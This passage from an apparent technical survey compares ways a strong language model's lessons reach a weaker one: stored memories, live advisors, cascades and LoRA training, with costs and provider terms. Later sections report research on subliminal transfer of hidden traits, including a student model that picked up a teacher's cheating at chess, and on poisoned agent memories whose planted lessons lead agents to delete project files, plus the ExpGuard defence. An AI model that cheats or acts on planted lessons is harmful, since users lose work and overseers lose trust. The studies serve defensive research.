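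Li and colleagues report that SEAM scored highest on all four mathematics benchmarks with both readers, against competitors that included three systems that retrieve stored experience. A model with 0.6 billion weights is unlikely to solve many problems that a model with four or eight billion cannot, so the hidden-answer explanation is less plausible here than for the coaches. The small model more probably learned which reminders and plans help the larger one solve problems.

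SEAM also doesn't use a stored memory. Its small model holds the lessons in its weights and writes new guidance for every problem, so it has to keep running for as long as the reader is in use.

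## Whether the strong model is needed only to build the memory or also to run it

SEAM's guidance stops when its small writer stops running, but a stored memory remains usable after the strong model that wrote it stops running. The strong model can also revise the memory occasionally, or stay available while the reader works.

| | Writes once | Returns at intervals | Helps during live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
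| What the strong model receives | Practice tasks and the reader's attempts at them | The same, plus records of failures since its last visit | Part or all of the task in progress |
| What happens if access ends | The memory keeps working but stops improving | The last version keeps working and slowly goes out of date | The reader continues alone, with whatever memory it has |
| Who can correct a new error | People, or the reader itself | The writer at its next visit, and people before then | The strong model, though often only for that task |

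Access to the strong model can end because its provider retires it, raises its price, changes its terms or has an outage. Access to the reader can end for the same reasons if it is a closed-weight model. MAGE avoids that risk for the reader by using open-weight models, which can run on the user's own hardware.

### How much MAGE relies on Claude

Yang and colleagues count no further calls to Claude once MAGE's graph is frozen. Their count excludes the grading of test answers, which the reader model doesn't need.

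The paper reports Claude's share of model calls in the build phase as 1.91% in the text and 2.12% in the accompanying table. The lower figure comes from 36 logged runs, while the table gives a total of 52. The table counts 7,122 calls to Claude and 336,272 to the reader. The 2.12% is the ratio of Claude calls to reader calls, and Claude's share of all 343,394 calls is 2.07%.

The totals don't match the rest of the table. The rows for individual benchmarks add up to 42 runs. Multiplying each row's average by its number of runs gives about 12,200 calls to Claude and 458,000 to the reader, both well above the totals reported for 52 runs. By that count, Claude makes 2.6% of the calls.

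Claude's share also varies widely between benchmarks. It is at most 0.9% in Crafter and between 11.9% and 14.7% in the WebQA runs. Crafter, the survival game, produces more than half of all reader calls because the reader has to choose an action at every step. Without Crafter, the overall share rises to about 5%.

Even an accurate count of calls wouldn't show the cost, because calls differ in length and models differ in price. If a call to Claude cost 20 times as much as a call to the reader, Claude's 2.07% of the calls would account for about 30% of the bill. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of tokens or the total cost of building a graph.

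The number of calls to Claude also doesn't measure how much the learning depends on Claude. Some calls grade the reader's answers, and one call may grade several. In the GSM8K run described earlier, Llama attempted questions 1,276 times, counting retries, but GSM8K runs average only 229 calls to Claude. Claude therefore probably graded answers in batches, or the software checked the easy ones without it. Without Claude's grades or some other way to check answers, the build phase would have no signal to learn from.

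### How long the reader takes without Claude

Once the graph is finished, Qwen3-8B running on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, takes between 5.66 seconds per question on GSM8K and 28.33 seconds on STBench. Answering directly without memory takes 4.98 and 6.43 seconds respectively. Across seven benchmarks, MAGE takes 1.1 to 4.5 times as long as a direct answer but is always faster than a majority vote over ten answers.

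Searching the memory takes less than 50 milliseconds, so most of the extra time comes from running the reader. On RealMath, a question takes 12.23 seconds when the reader answers in one call and 19.15 seconds when it applies several skills in sequence. If quick replies matter, the reader could answer in one call, with some loss of accuracy.

### Replacing Claude with an open-weight writer

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the build phase needs a closed-weight model. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model they ran locally, write three RealMath graphs for Qwen3-8B. The 12-point average improvement reported earlier comes from this test. Exact match rose with two of the graphs and stayed the same with the third. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.5 points higher with one of these graphs than without it (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 15.5).

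So a useful graph doesn't require Claude, at least on this benchmark. It's unclear how much quality is lost by using Qwen instead, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare graphs built by the two models under the same scoring. They also didn't repeat the test on other benchmarks.

Anyone who can run Qwen3-32B locally could also have it answer the questions directly. In a separate comparison, MAGE with its 8B reader scored 83.1% on RealMath, while Qwen3-32B answering in one call scored 60.6%. MAGE led by only about 4 F1 points on HotpotQA and WebQA. For questions like those, using the larger model directly might be simpler than building and maintaining a graph.

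Another test changed writers partway through. Qwen3-32B began three graphs, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over for the next two rounds. All ten original skills remained, the links between them stayed the same, and the reader's score rose by an average of 0.8 points without falling in any run. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence of stability and do not claim that it shows improvement or that the writer's quality doesn't matter.

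The test also made the less worrying switch, from a local writer to a model on Google's service. A developer who loses access to a closed-weight writer would have to move to a local one. Two rounds are too few to show whether a new writer would gradually change how the graph develops.

### What happens to a memory after its writer leaves

A finished memory can contain tools as well as text. In *AgentDistill* (2025), a teacher agent creates packages of reusable tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Student agents use them, and neither the teacher nor the students need training. The students can keep using the tools without access to the teacher, but a tool that relies on an outside service may break when that service changes.

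Written lessons go out of date too. Yang and colleagues simulated this by adding 2,310 outdated copies to a memory of 462 entries. Ordinary retrieval then returned outdated entries for 33 of 200 questions. When each outdated entry was labeled as replaced by a newer one, the software excluded them all. The reader model then gave the same answers as it did without the outdated copies.

But someone first has to notice that an entry is outdated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting new contradictions remains unsolved. Suppose the museum in the earlier example raises its limit from ten visitors per booking to fifteen. The reader will keep splitting parties of twelve, and since every booking still succeeds, no failure will reveal the outdated rule.

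Bringing the writer back can solve this problem, but its revisions can also lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues examined 43 cases in which MAGE tested an update during the build phase and rejected it. Those updates would have lowered accuracy by an average of 28.3 points. Restoring the earlier settings returned the score to at least its previous level in 30 of the 43 cases.

A deployed system would need a similar check before accepting each revision, which would require a set of current tasks with known answers. It would also have to collect failures to send to the writer. If those failures come from real customers, the records may contain private information that the original practice tasks didn't contain.

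### Stored examples with a live fallback

Other systems keep the strong model available for steps that the memory doesn't cover. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a set of practice tasks and saved its plans, reasoning and actions. The weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, then received the most relevant excerpts at every step of a new task.

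The reader proposes three actions for each step. If all three agree, the software carries out the first. If they differ, Claude chooses the action. A system that passes difficult cases from a cheap model to an expensive one is called a cascade. In AppWorld, different pieces of code can do the same thing, so another call to GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the three proposals are equivalent.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each arrangement completed and its running cost as a percentage of the cost of using Claude throughout. It leaves out the cost of collecting the examples.

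| Arrangement | ALFWorld, success | ALFWorld, cost | AppWorld, success | AppWorld, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude throughout | 89 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Reader alone | 18 | 31 | 28 | 9 |
| Reader with fallback only | 63 | 42 | 41 | 30 |
| Reader with stored examples | 87 | 43 | 55 | 15 |
| Reader with both | 96 | 41 | 66 | 29 |

The fourth row shows roughly how the reader would perform if access to Claude ended after the build phase. Success would fall from 96% to 87% in ALFWorld, close to Claude's own 89%, and from 66% to 55% in AppWorld. Most of the reader's improvement on both benchmarks comes from the stored examples, which would still be available.

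With the examples in place, the software calls Claude on 3.9% of steps in ALFWorld and 22.2% in AppWorld. Based on the paper's token counts and prices, Claude's share of the cost is larger, at about 9% in ALFWorld and about 36% in AppWorld.

Claude's ALFWorld score rose to 94% when it received the same stored examples as the combined system. Sarukkai and colleagues give the combined system's score as 96% in the main results and 94% in an appendix, so the two are about equal once both have the examples. The combined system's lead over Claude without the examples therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1-mini became the better model.

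Most of the remaining gap between the combined system and Claude is on the hardest tasks. On the easiest third or so of AppWorld tasks, the combined system completes 91%, against 96% for Claude. On the hardest group, it completes 43%, against 71%. Sending every task in the hardest group to Claude raises overall success to 78%, but it also raises the cost to 71% of what it would be if Claude handled every task.

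Sarukkai and colleagues also examined 53 AppWorld tasks that Claude completed but the reader failed when it had examples and no fallback. They had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare the attempts with the examples the reader had seen. Gemini attributed 48 of the failures to the examples, and in 33 of those the examples didn't show something the task required. For instance, one task was to remove songs from a Spotify queue, and the reader had an example of how to look up the queue but none of how to delete songs from it.

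The fallback can help with a gap like this but doesn't close it, because Sarukkai and colleagues keep the collection of examples fixed after the build phase, so Claude's live answers don't enter the memory. The next time a task requires deleting songs, the reader will still lack the example. Saving successful answers from the fallback would let the system learn from them and might gradually reduce the number of calls to Claude.

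Agreement among the reader's proposals is also an imperfect sign that the reader is right. If the reader proposes the same wrong action three times, the software carries it out without calling Claude. This is more likely when the reader's output varies little, and the default settings in these experiments keep that variation low.

### An adviser that the weaker model can call

In a cascade, software decides when to involve the strong model, but Anthropic sells a service in which the weaker model decides. The service's documentation, *Advisor tool*, calls the weaker model the executor and the stronger one the advisor. The executor does the task and can ask for advice the same way it calls any other tool.

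The executor chooses only when to consult the advisor. Anthropic's server then sends the advisor the whole conversation, including the developer's instructions, the list of available tools, and the results of earlier actions. The advisor can't use tools. It returns a plan or correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long, and the executor continues. For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests two or three consultations, including one before the executor commits to an approach and one when the task appears complete.

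If the advisor is overloaded or unavailable, the executor receives an error message and continues without advice, so the quality of the result may fall to what the executor can manage alone. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) gives an idea of the possible loss on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.7% without it.

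A stronger executor loses less. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with Opus's advice than alone, and the cost per task was 11.9% lower. But the runs also differed in other ways. Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and only the run with an advisor used Anthropic's recommended instructions for coding. Turning off extended reasoning could explain part of the saving.

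Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that the newer pairing of Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 comes within 10% of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the score at about 92% of Fable 5's, with roughly one consultation per task. Neither source gives Sonnet 5's score without advice, so these figures don't show how much the advice contributed.

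The arrangement also relies on the weaker model to recognise when it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult the advisor if it hadn't done so by its second turn raised its success rate by about 7 points. But on tasks where the executor normally waited until at least the seventh turn, the same reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The reminder may have led the executor to ask before it had gathered enough information for the advice to be useful.

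Whether a developer can save this service's advice depends on the advisor model. When Claude Opus 5.5 is the advisor, the advice is encrypted. The executor can use it in that turn and later turns of the same conversation, but the developer can't read it, check it for errors or copy it into a memory. A developer who wants to turn live consultations into lasting lessons would therefore need an advisor that returns readable advice, such as Opus 4.8.

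### Dividing the work between a local and a remote model

The advisor receives everything the executor receives, but the strong model in *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) receives much less. A small model on the user's device reads a long document, while GPT-4o, running on OpenAI's service, is given the question but not the full document.

In the simpler version, the two models exchange messages until GPT-4o gives an answer. The small local model often struggled because GPT-4o gave it multi-step instructions that applied to the whole document. In the improved version, GPT-4o writes a program that divides the document into sections and creates a simple job for each one, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. The local model does the jobs in parallel and discards those for which it finds no answer. GPT-4o then combines the remaining results, or writes another program if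 it needs more information. Each question therefore requires at least two steps by GPT-4o.

The next table shows the average percentage of correct answers about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. GPT-4o scored 72.4% when it read the full documents itself.

| Local model | Alone | Exchanging messages with GPT-4o | Doing jobs set by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 44.4 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
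| Llama, 3B | 21.3 | 51.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen, 3B | 14.0 | 23.6 | 67.6 |

With the 8B model, the improved version cost 4.2 cents per question, compared with 23.3 cents for GPT-4o alone. These figures include only the cost of the remote service, not the cost of running the local model.

This arrangement depends on the strong model much more than the cascade does. If access to GPT-4o ended, the 8B model would lose about 26 points and the 3B Qwen model about 54. GPT-4o writes a new program for each question, so the local model has no stored guidance to use instead. Saving the programs might preserve some of the benefit, since questions about annual reports are often about similar figures, but Narayan and colleagues don't test whether the programs would work on other documents.

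Keeping the document on the device reduces how much of it the remote model receives, but doesn't guarantee privacy. The extracts sent to GPT-4o are the passages most relevant to the question, and in a medical record those may be the most sensitive. Narayan and colleagues don't study privacy.

### When a memory pays for itself

Building a memory costs money before it saves any. Let B be the cost of the build phase, s the cost of having the strong model do a task, and r the cost of having the reader do it with the memory. The number of tasks needed to recover the initial cost is:

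N = B / (s − r)

Suppose a memory costs $200 to build, each task takes one call, and a call costs $0.05 with the strong model and $0.005 with the reader. Using the reader saves $0.045 per task, so the savings cover the cost of building the memory after about 4,444 tasks.

The tenfold difference in price is realistic for some pairs of models. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and Haiku 4.5 at $1. Fable 5 is only five times as expensive as Sonnet 5, which costs $2. The retrieved entries also tend to make the reader's prompt longer. In Sarukkai and colleagues' AppWorld tests, the stored examples raised the reader's input from about 118,000 to 217,000 tokens per task, even though it finished in fewer steps.

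Using the same formula, Sarukkai and colleagues calculate much earlier break-even points for their own system. In ALFWorld, the 500 practice tasks cost $29.50 and each later task saves 3.5 cents compared with using Claude throughout, so the system breaks even after 843 tasks. In AppWorld, the practice tasks cost $86.73 and each later task saves 42 cents, so it breaks even after 207. These calculations include the cost of the live fallback.

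Frequent changes to the tasks can remove the saving. If the developer has to rebuild the memory after every T tasks, the average cost per task is:

r + B / T

In the invented example, rebuilding the memory every 10,000 tasks brings the average cost to 2.5 cents per task, half the strong model's price. Rebuilding every 2,000 tasks raises the average to 10.5 cents, about twice the strong model's price. A memory that becomes obsolete in fewer than 4,444 tasks never pays for itself. If revising only the affected entries cost $40, instead of $200 for a full rebuild, the revision would pay for itself after 889 tasks.

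Live help changes the calculation less if the reader seldom needs it. If the strong model also has to handle one task in twenty, at the full $0.05 each, the average saving falls from 4.5 to 4.25 cents per task, and the break-even point rises to about 4,706 tasks. If it has to handle one task in five, the break-even point is about 5,714 tasks.

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can matter more than the price of the models. If the reader fails on five more tasks in every hundred than the strong model, and each failure costs a dollar to fix, the average task costs 5 cents more, which exceeds the entire saving. The AppWorld result of 207 tasks also leaves out this cost, although the cheaper system completes 66% of the tasks and Claude completes 83%.

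A strong model may also cost less per task than its price per token suggests, because it often needs fewer attempts. Anthropic recommends starting with its most capable generally available model for this reason. Anthropic profits from that choice, but a developer can check the claim by measuring each model's cost per completed task before paying for a build phase.

### What providers allow

Access also depends on the provider's terms. In 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted the use of their services to develop competing AI models. Providers revise these terms often, so a developer needs to check the current version both when building the memory and while using it.

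These restrictions most directly address distillation, which here means training a rival model's weights on a provider's outputs. A written memory is harder to classify. The weights of the model that reads it don't change, so on a narrow interpretation nobody has trained or developed a model. On a broader interpretation, the memory helps to build a system that competes with the provider's own, and Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 mentioned competing products and services as well as the training of competing models.

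Which model reads the notes probably matters. Notes Claude writes for another Claude model raise little concern about competition, because the customer still pays Anthropic for every task. With notes written for an open-weight model, the customer could stop paying Anthropic for those tasks. The purpose may matter too, since a museum that uses such notes for its own bookings isn't selling a rival AI service.

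Later uses can also change the answer. If a developer uses a memory as text in a prompt and then trains the reader on the same entries, the second step is ordinary distillation. Recording which model wrote each entry would help, because a graph like MAGE's mixes the strong model's corrections with the reader's own answers. Published research offers little guidance on these questions. Yang and colleagues, for example, say they didn't document the terms of use for all the models and tools in their experiments.

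## Lessons kept in text compared with lessons trained into weights

A developer who has collected a strong model's lessons can put them in the weaker model's prompt or train the weaker model on them. After training, the weaker model can work without the text, but people lose much of their control over individual lessons.

| | Text in an external memory | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The store can keep growing, but the prompt holds only a few entries at a time | Thousands of examples can influence every answer |
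| Cost per use | The reader processes the retrieved text for every task | Little or nothing once training ends |
| Forgetting | Old entries stay intact, though retrieval may miss them | Later training can weaken earlier abilities |
| Removal | Someone deletes the entry and anything derived from it | Someone undoes a whole round of training, or retrains |
| Transfer | Another model can read the same text, with varying benefit | The changes fit one model, and others need their own training |
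| Inspection | People can read what the reader received | People can read the training data but not what the model learned from it |

### How LoRA changes a model

Most of the trained readers in this section use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for one matrix of weights:

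W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the original matrix, and W is the one the model uses after training. B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is the rank, so together they contain far fewer numbers than W₀. α controls the size of the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full training would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

The product of B and A is the same size as W₀, so a developer can add it to W₀ once and the model then runs as fast as before. If the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file, they can detach it later to get the original model back. But the adapter blends everything it learned from its examples, so nobody can delete just one lesson from it.

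### Using both kinds of lesson together

*DuoMem* (Hosseini, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) gave small readers both lessons in text and lessons trained into their weights on ALFWorld, a simulated household. The writer, Qwen2.5-72B, attempted each of 3,553 training tasks several times and produced 11,434 successful trajectories.

To build the memory, a model condenses trajectories into scripts of about 70 tokens. For each new task, the software retrieves the ten closest scripts and adds them to the prompt, along with one complete example that the researchers wrote by hand. For the training, each step of a trajectory becomes a training example, in which the reader receives everything up to that point and learns to produce the writer's next action.

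The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The scripts come from either the reader or the writer, and every column with scripts also includes the handmade example.

| Reader | No help | Reader's scripts | Writer's scripts | Training only | Training and reader's scripts | Training and writer's scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2B | 2.1 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 40.7 | 46.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 72.1 | 77.9 |
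| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 14.3 | 41.4 | 46.4 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 66.4 |

Whether lessons work better as text or as training depends on the model. Text alone beats training alone for both Qwen models, but training is far better for the smallest Gemma model, and the two are close for the largest Gemma model.

Three of the four readers did best with both the writer's scripts and training. For Gemma 3, the scripts alone add 32 points over no help, training alone adds 35, and the two together add 52, which is less than the sum of 67. The scripts and the training therefore teach some of the same things, as expected, since both cover how to do the same household tasks. Hosseini and colleagues report that the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, but their baseline is Gemma 3's score with its own scripts.

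Qwen3-8B gained nothing from combining training with memory. Training lowered its score without memory, and with both it only matched the score it had reached untrained with its own scripts. Its best result, 67.1%, came from using the handmade example with no scripts or training. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that training helps most when the writer is much better than the reader.

Of the three untrained Qwen and Gemma models above 2B parameters, two scored only 1.4 to 5 points higher with the writer's scripts than with their own, and the third scored lower. After training, the advantage grew to between 3.6 and 10 points across all four readers. Training may have made the readers better at following good instructions.

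Hosseini and colleagues describe a test set of 134 tasks and a separate set of 140 for choosing the training settings, but their percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 140. Many of them, including 77.9%, are impossible with 134. If the scores come from the 140 tasks used to choose the settings, the trained readers probably look somewhat better than they are.

Training made the reader faster. With the writer's scripts, Qwen3-4B took 11.2 seconds per task before training and 4.9 seconds after. The number of steps fell only from 24.3 to 20.6, so each step must also have become faster, probably because the trained model writes less before it acts. Storage hardly matters, since the adapter is about 12 MB and the full set of scripts about 4 MB. When the model runs, the memory adds about 1,200 tokens to the prompt.

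### MAGE compared with trained models

Yang and colleagues compared text with training more directly on 120 GSM8K questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and the same set of trajectories throughout. The model answered 92.5% of the questions correctly with an external memory, 78.3% after LoRA training gated by the graph's mastery values, and 57.5% after ungated training. Yang and colleagues don't explain the gate, but it presumably limits training to skills the model has already mastered.

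The memory's lead over gated training is 17 questions, too large for an unlucky choice of questions to explain. But it doesn't settle whether text is the better place for lessons, because LoRA's results depend heavily on how the developer sets it up. Hosseini and colleagues tried three ranks and four learning rates. Changing only how much of each trajectory went into the training examples raised Qwen3-4B's score without memory from 27.9% to 42.1%, a difference as large as MAGE's lead. Yang and colleagues give no rank, learning rate or number of runs for their test, so a better-tuned adapter might have closed the gap.

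The stored lessons may also account for only part of MAGE's advantage over gated training. In the GSM8K run described earlier, Llama scored 87% in the first round, before its memory contained anything, which is already well above the 78.3% from gated training. If the trained models answered without MAGE's skills and prompts, the two methods differed in more than where they stored lessons.

Another comparison tested SkillRL and MAGE on the same 100 tasks in WebShop, the simulated online shop, both using Qwen2.5-7B. SkillRL trains the model's weights and also gives it a bank of written skills, while MAGE leaves the weights frozen. The task score gives partial credit, and strict success requires the purchase to meet every requirement.

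| System | Task score | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| MAGE, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| MAGE, Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 84.0 |

The two systems are about equal on the 7B model, since MAGE's scores vary between runs by more than the differences in the table. This is a good result for the frozen reader, which did about as well without any training. But SkillRL uses text too, so the comparison doesn't show how well training would work by itself. Replacing the reader with Qwen3-8B changed the scores much more than switching between the two systems did, and a developer who relies on text can replace the reader without repeating any training.

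### Correcting a lesson or moving it

Anyone who notices that a rule is outdated, such as the museum's limit on party size, can correct its entry in a minute. If the developer has also trained the model on the old rule, the model may keep following it even when the prompt gives the new one.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) demonstrates this conflict in a small experiment. The researchers told a model where an invented person lived and then asked it for that person's city. In the printed examples, the untrained model always repeated the city in the prompt. A model trained on invented names and cities usually did too, but for one name it gave a different city a probability of 64% and the city in the prompt only 16%. A system that keeps lessons in both text and weights, as DuoMem does, therefore needs corrections in both.

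Lessons are also easier to move between models while they are text. An adapter fits the matrices of one model, so Hosseini and colleagues had to train a new one for every reader, though they could reuse the writer's trajectories each time. MAGE's graph helped Llama even though a different model had read it during the build phase. Earlier transfers show that a new reader may benefit less than the original one, but it can use the text immediately.

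### Whether the reader follows what people can read

When lessons are kept as readable text, people can look up the entries behind a bad answer, correct one, and run the task again to see what changes. Checking a large memory thoroughly is slow, though. At about six characters per word, DuoMem's 4 MB of scripts would come to some 650,000 words, which would take days to review.

Reading the memory also shows only what the agent received, not whether the agent used it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use their stored experience by damaging it in several ways and measuring how much the agents' success changed. The tests covered four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with 13 models and nine sets of tasks.

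The agents' performance depended much more on complete trajectories than on condensed lessons, such as general insights and summaries. On most tasks, performance fell sharply when the researchers emptied the trajectories or replaced them with ones from unrelated tasks. When the researchers garbled the lessons, swapped in irrelevant ones or replaced them with strings of meaningless symbols, the agents usually did about as well as before. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons' content.

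ReasoningBank stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing their content with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. Part of the benefit seems to come from having a block of text where the lessons go, regardless of its content.

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. Many lessons are too vague to change a decision. The current attempt also influences a model's output more than retrieved advice does, which they confirmed by estimating the influence of each part of the prompt. On some questions, the model can already answer without the advice. On two sets of questions that require several facts, damaging either kind of experience changed the score by no more than five questions out of 100.

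When condensed lessons had an effect, it was sometimes harmful: agents failed web tasks that they had completed without lessons. In 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, a lesson drew the agent away from the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Flash was distracted less often, but it more often trusted a wrong assumption about the page or stopped too early.

These experiments mostly used lessons that a model had written for itself, which may contain little it didn't already know. Lessons from a stronger model could have more influence. The skills in Lan and colleagues' tests gave specific, mandatory steps, and they changed what weak models did, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Specific guidance may have more effect than general guidance, which would also fit Kim and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B benefited from worked code but gained nothing from the same steps described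 in prose.

If the model reading the memory ignores a lesson, correcting that lesson won't change the model's behavior. A developer who adds a safety rule to the memory therefore can't assume that the model will obey it, and has to test the model with and without the rule.

### What training data can pass on unseen

People can also inspect training data, but a model can learn things from it that inspection wouldn't reveal. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. As Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, the researchers instructed a model to love cats, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format. Another copy of the model, trained on the filtered sequences without the instruction, became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

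*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why this can happen. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance moved along it. Training on the teacher's data changes the student's weights by δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by:

‖δ‖² − 2ε (δ · Δ)

If δ points even slightly towards the teacher and is small enough, the result is negative and the student moves closer. For example, if ε is 1 and δ has length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3 with Δ, the change is 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05. The formula does not depend on whether the data mentions the trait.

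Passing a hidden preference from one model to another through training requires them to share starting weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original work a preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A strong writer and a weak reader usually have different starting weights, so the risk between them is probably lower. The risk could return if a developer trains a reader on answers that the same reader gave with a memory in its prompt. The memory would shape those answers, as an instruction to love cats would, and some of its influence might remain in the weights after someone deletes the text.

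Later experiments gave conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on matching prompts. One trained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when given none. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that hidden biases survived training of all the weights when the researchers changed the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. The effect therefore isn't limited to LoRA, although *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as brittle.

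Skills and behaviours can pass this way, as well as simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, with anything about letters or spelling filtered out. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58% of its games, compared with 11% before training. The chess student was trained using the teacher's probabilities for each token, which give more information than text alone. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reproduced the transfer of animal preferences in eight new training tasks and developed a method for finding and preventing it.

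A model trained on another model's scores can also pick up that model's traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained models with another model as the judge, and the judge's trait passed to the trained model in 17 of the 46 valid combinations they tested.

A frozen reader avoids all of these routes because none of its weights change. Text can still affect it in ways that people wouldn't notice. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study in which putting the number 087 in a prompt could make a model favour owls. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) found that harmless-looking prompt fragments, each with a weak effect, can together strongly control a model with fixed weights. These effects are still easier to investigate than trained ones. Removing the text removes its influence, so a developer can compare the reader's behaviour with and without any entry.

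### How a memory goes wrong

A memory can contain a lesson that was never true, one that is no longer true, or one that somebody planted. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false lesson. An unverified note equates routine cleanup with emptying the whole workspace, and the software turns the note into a general lesson. When a user later asks the agent to delete only temporary files and keep the project, the agent retrieves the lesson and deletes project files too.

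The lesson would have been harmless in a workspace that held only temporary files, so its danger depends on the task. The deletion also happens long after the original mistake, so its cause is hard to trace. An attacker can exploit the same delay by placing misleading content where an agent will record it, and an untrustworthy writer could do similar harm.

MAGE guards against bad updates by restoring its previous settings. The 43 rejected updates described earlier had lowered accuracy by 28.3 points on average and by 92.9 points in the worst case. Restoring the settings recovered 28.8 points on average, but in ten cases accuracy stayed more than a point below its level before the update.

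Some of that recovery may be chance, because the software steps in after an unusually low score, and a second test would tend to score higher even if nothing had changed. Restoring the settings doesn't remove new memories, so a false lesson that caused the drop stays in the graph, where the reader may retrieve it again.

Keeping everything also means keeping outdated entries. In a test by Yang and colleagues, outdated copies made up 83% of the memory but only 21% of the entries that ordinary similarity search returned (93 of 442), so the search avoided most of them. Labels kept out the rest without slowing the search, but only because the researchers already knew which entries were outdated.

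### Checking a lesson before the reader sees it

ExpGuard checks each retrieved lesson before it reaches the agent. Because a lesson's danger depends on the task as well as the text, ExpGuard builds a small graph of the actions that led to the lesson, the files or other resources those actions read or changed, and the current task so far. A neural network then estimates the probability that the lesson will help an attack succeed and the probability that it will make the legitimate task fail.

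To train this network, Chen and colleagues saved the state of a task just before the agent would use a lesson. They ran the task from that point with the original lesson, then again with a version whose instructions they had rewritten to have no practical effect. If an attack succeeded only with the original lesson, they marked that lesson as an attack risk. If the agent completed the task only with the rewritten version, they marked the original lesson as a risk to the task. They left out cases whose outcome they couldn't judge. They do these repeated runs only during training.

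In use, ExpGuard takes the higher of the two probabilities. If that probability reaches a set threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson, keeping the useful parts, and the network checks the new version. The agent doesn't receive lessons that are still too risky after several attempts.

Chen and colleagues measured what share of risky lessons each method found when it was allowed to flag 10% of the safe ones. ExpGuard found 69% to 76%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, found 41% to 49%. Even a very capable model can therefore miss the danger in a lesson it reads, which weakens the claim that text is easy to oversee.

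ExpGuard also raises many false alarms, because most lessons are safe. On one benchmark, about 104 of every 1,000 lessons were risky. ExpGuard would find 75 of them and also flag about 90 safe ones. This is a good reason to repair flagged lessons instead of throwing them away.

The researchers then tested the whole system against three kinds of attack on three benchmarks. ExpGuard reduced the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 45–72% to 9–27%, and raised the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed from 19–44% to 60–71%. Zhao and colleagues' agents often ignored damaged lessons, but these agents acted on planted ones, so a coherent, specific instruction is evidently harder to ignore than garbled advice.

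Checking lessons too strictly can reduce task completion. With the threshold at zero, ExpGuard withheld every lesson and no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks. Undefended agents completed more than that while under attack, so on these benchmarks having no memory was worse for the user's task than having a corrupted one. Task completion was highest at thresholds between 0.076 and 0.093, depending on the benchmark. A developer would need tasks with known outcomes to choose a threshold.

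ExpGuard runs only when an agent explicitly retrieves a lesson, so text that enters the prompt by another route needs its own check. ExpGuard added an average of 9.7 seconds and about 1,600 tokens to each task. That overhead may be acceptable for long tasks, but the added time is more than the 5.7 seconds MAGE takes to answer a GSM8K question.

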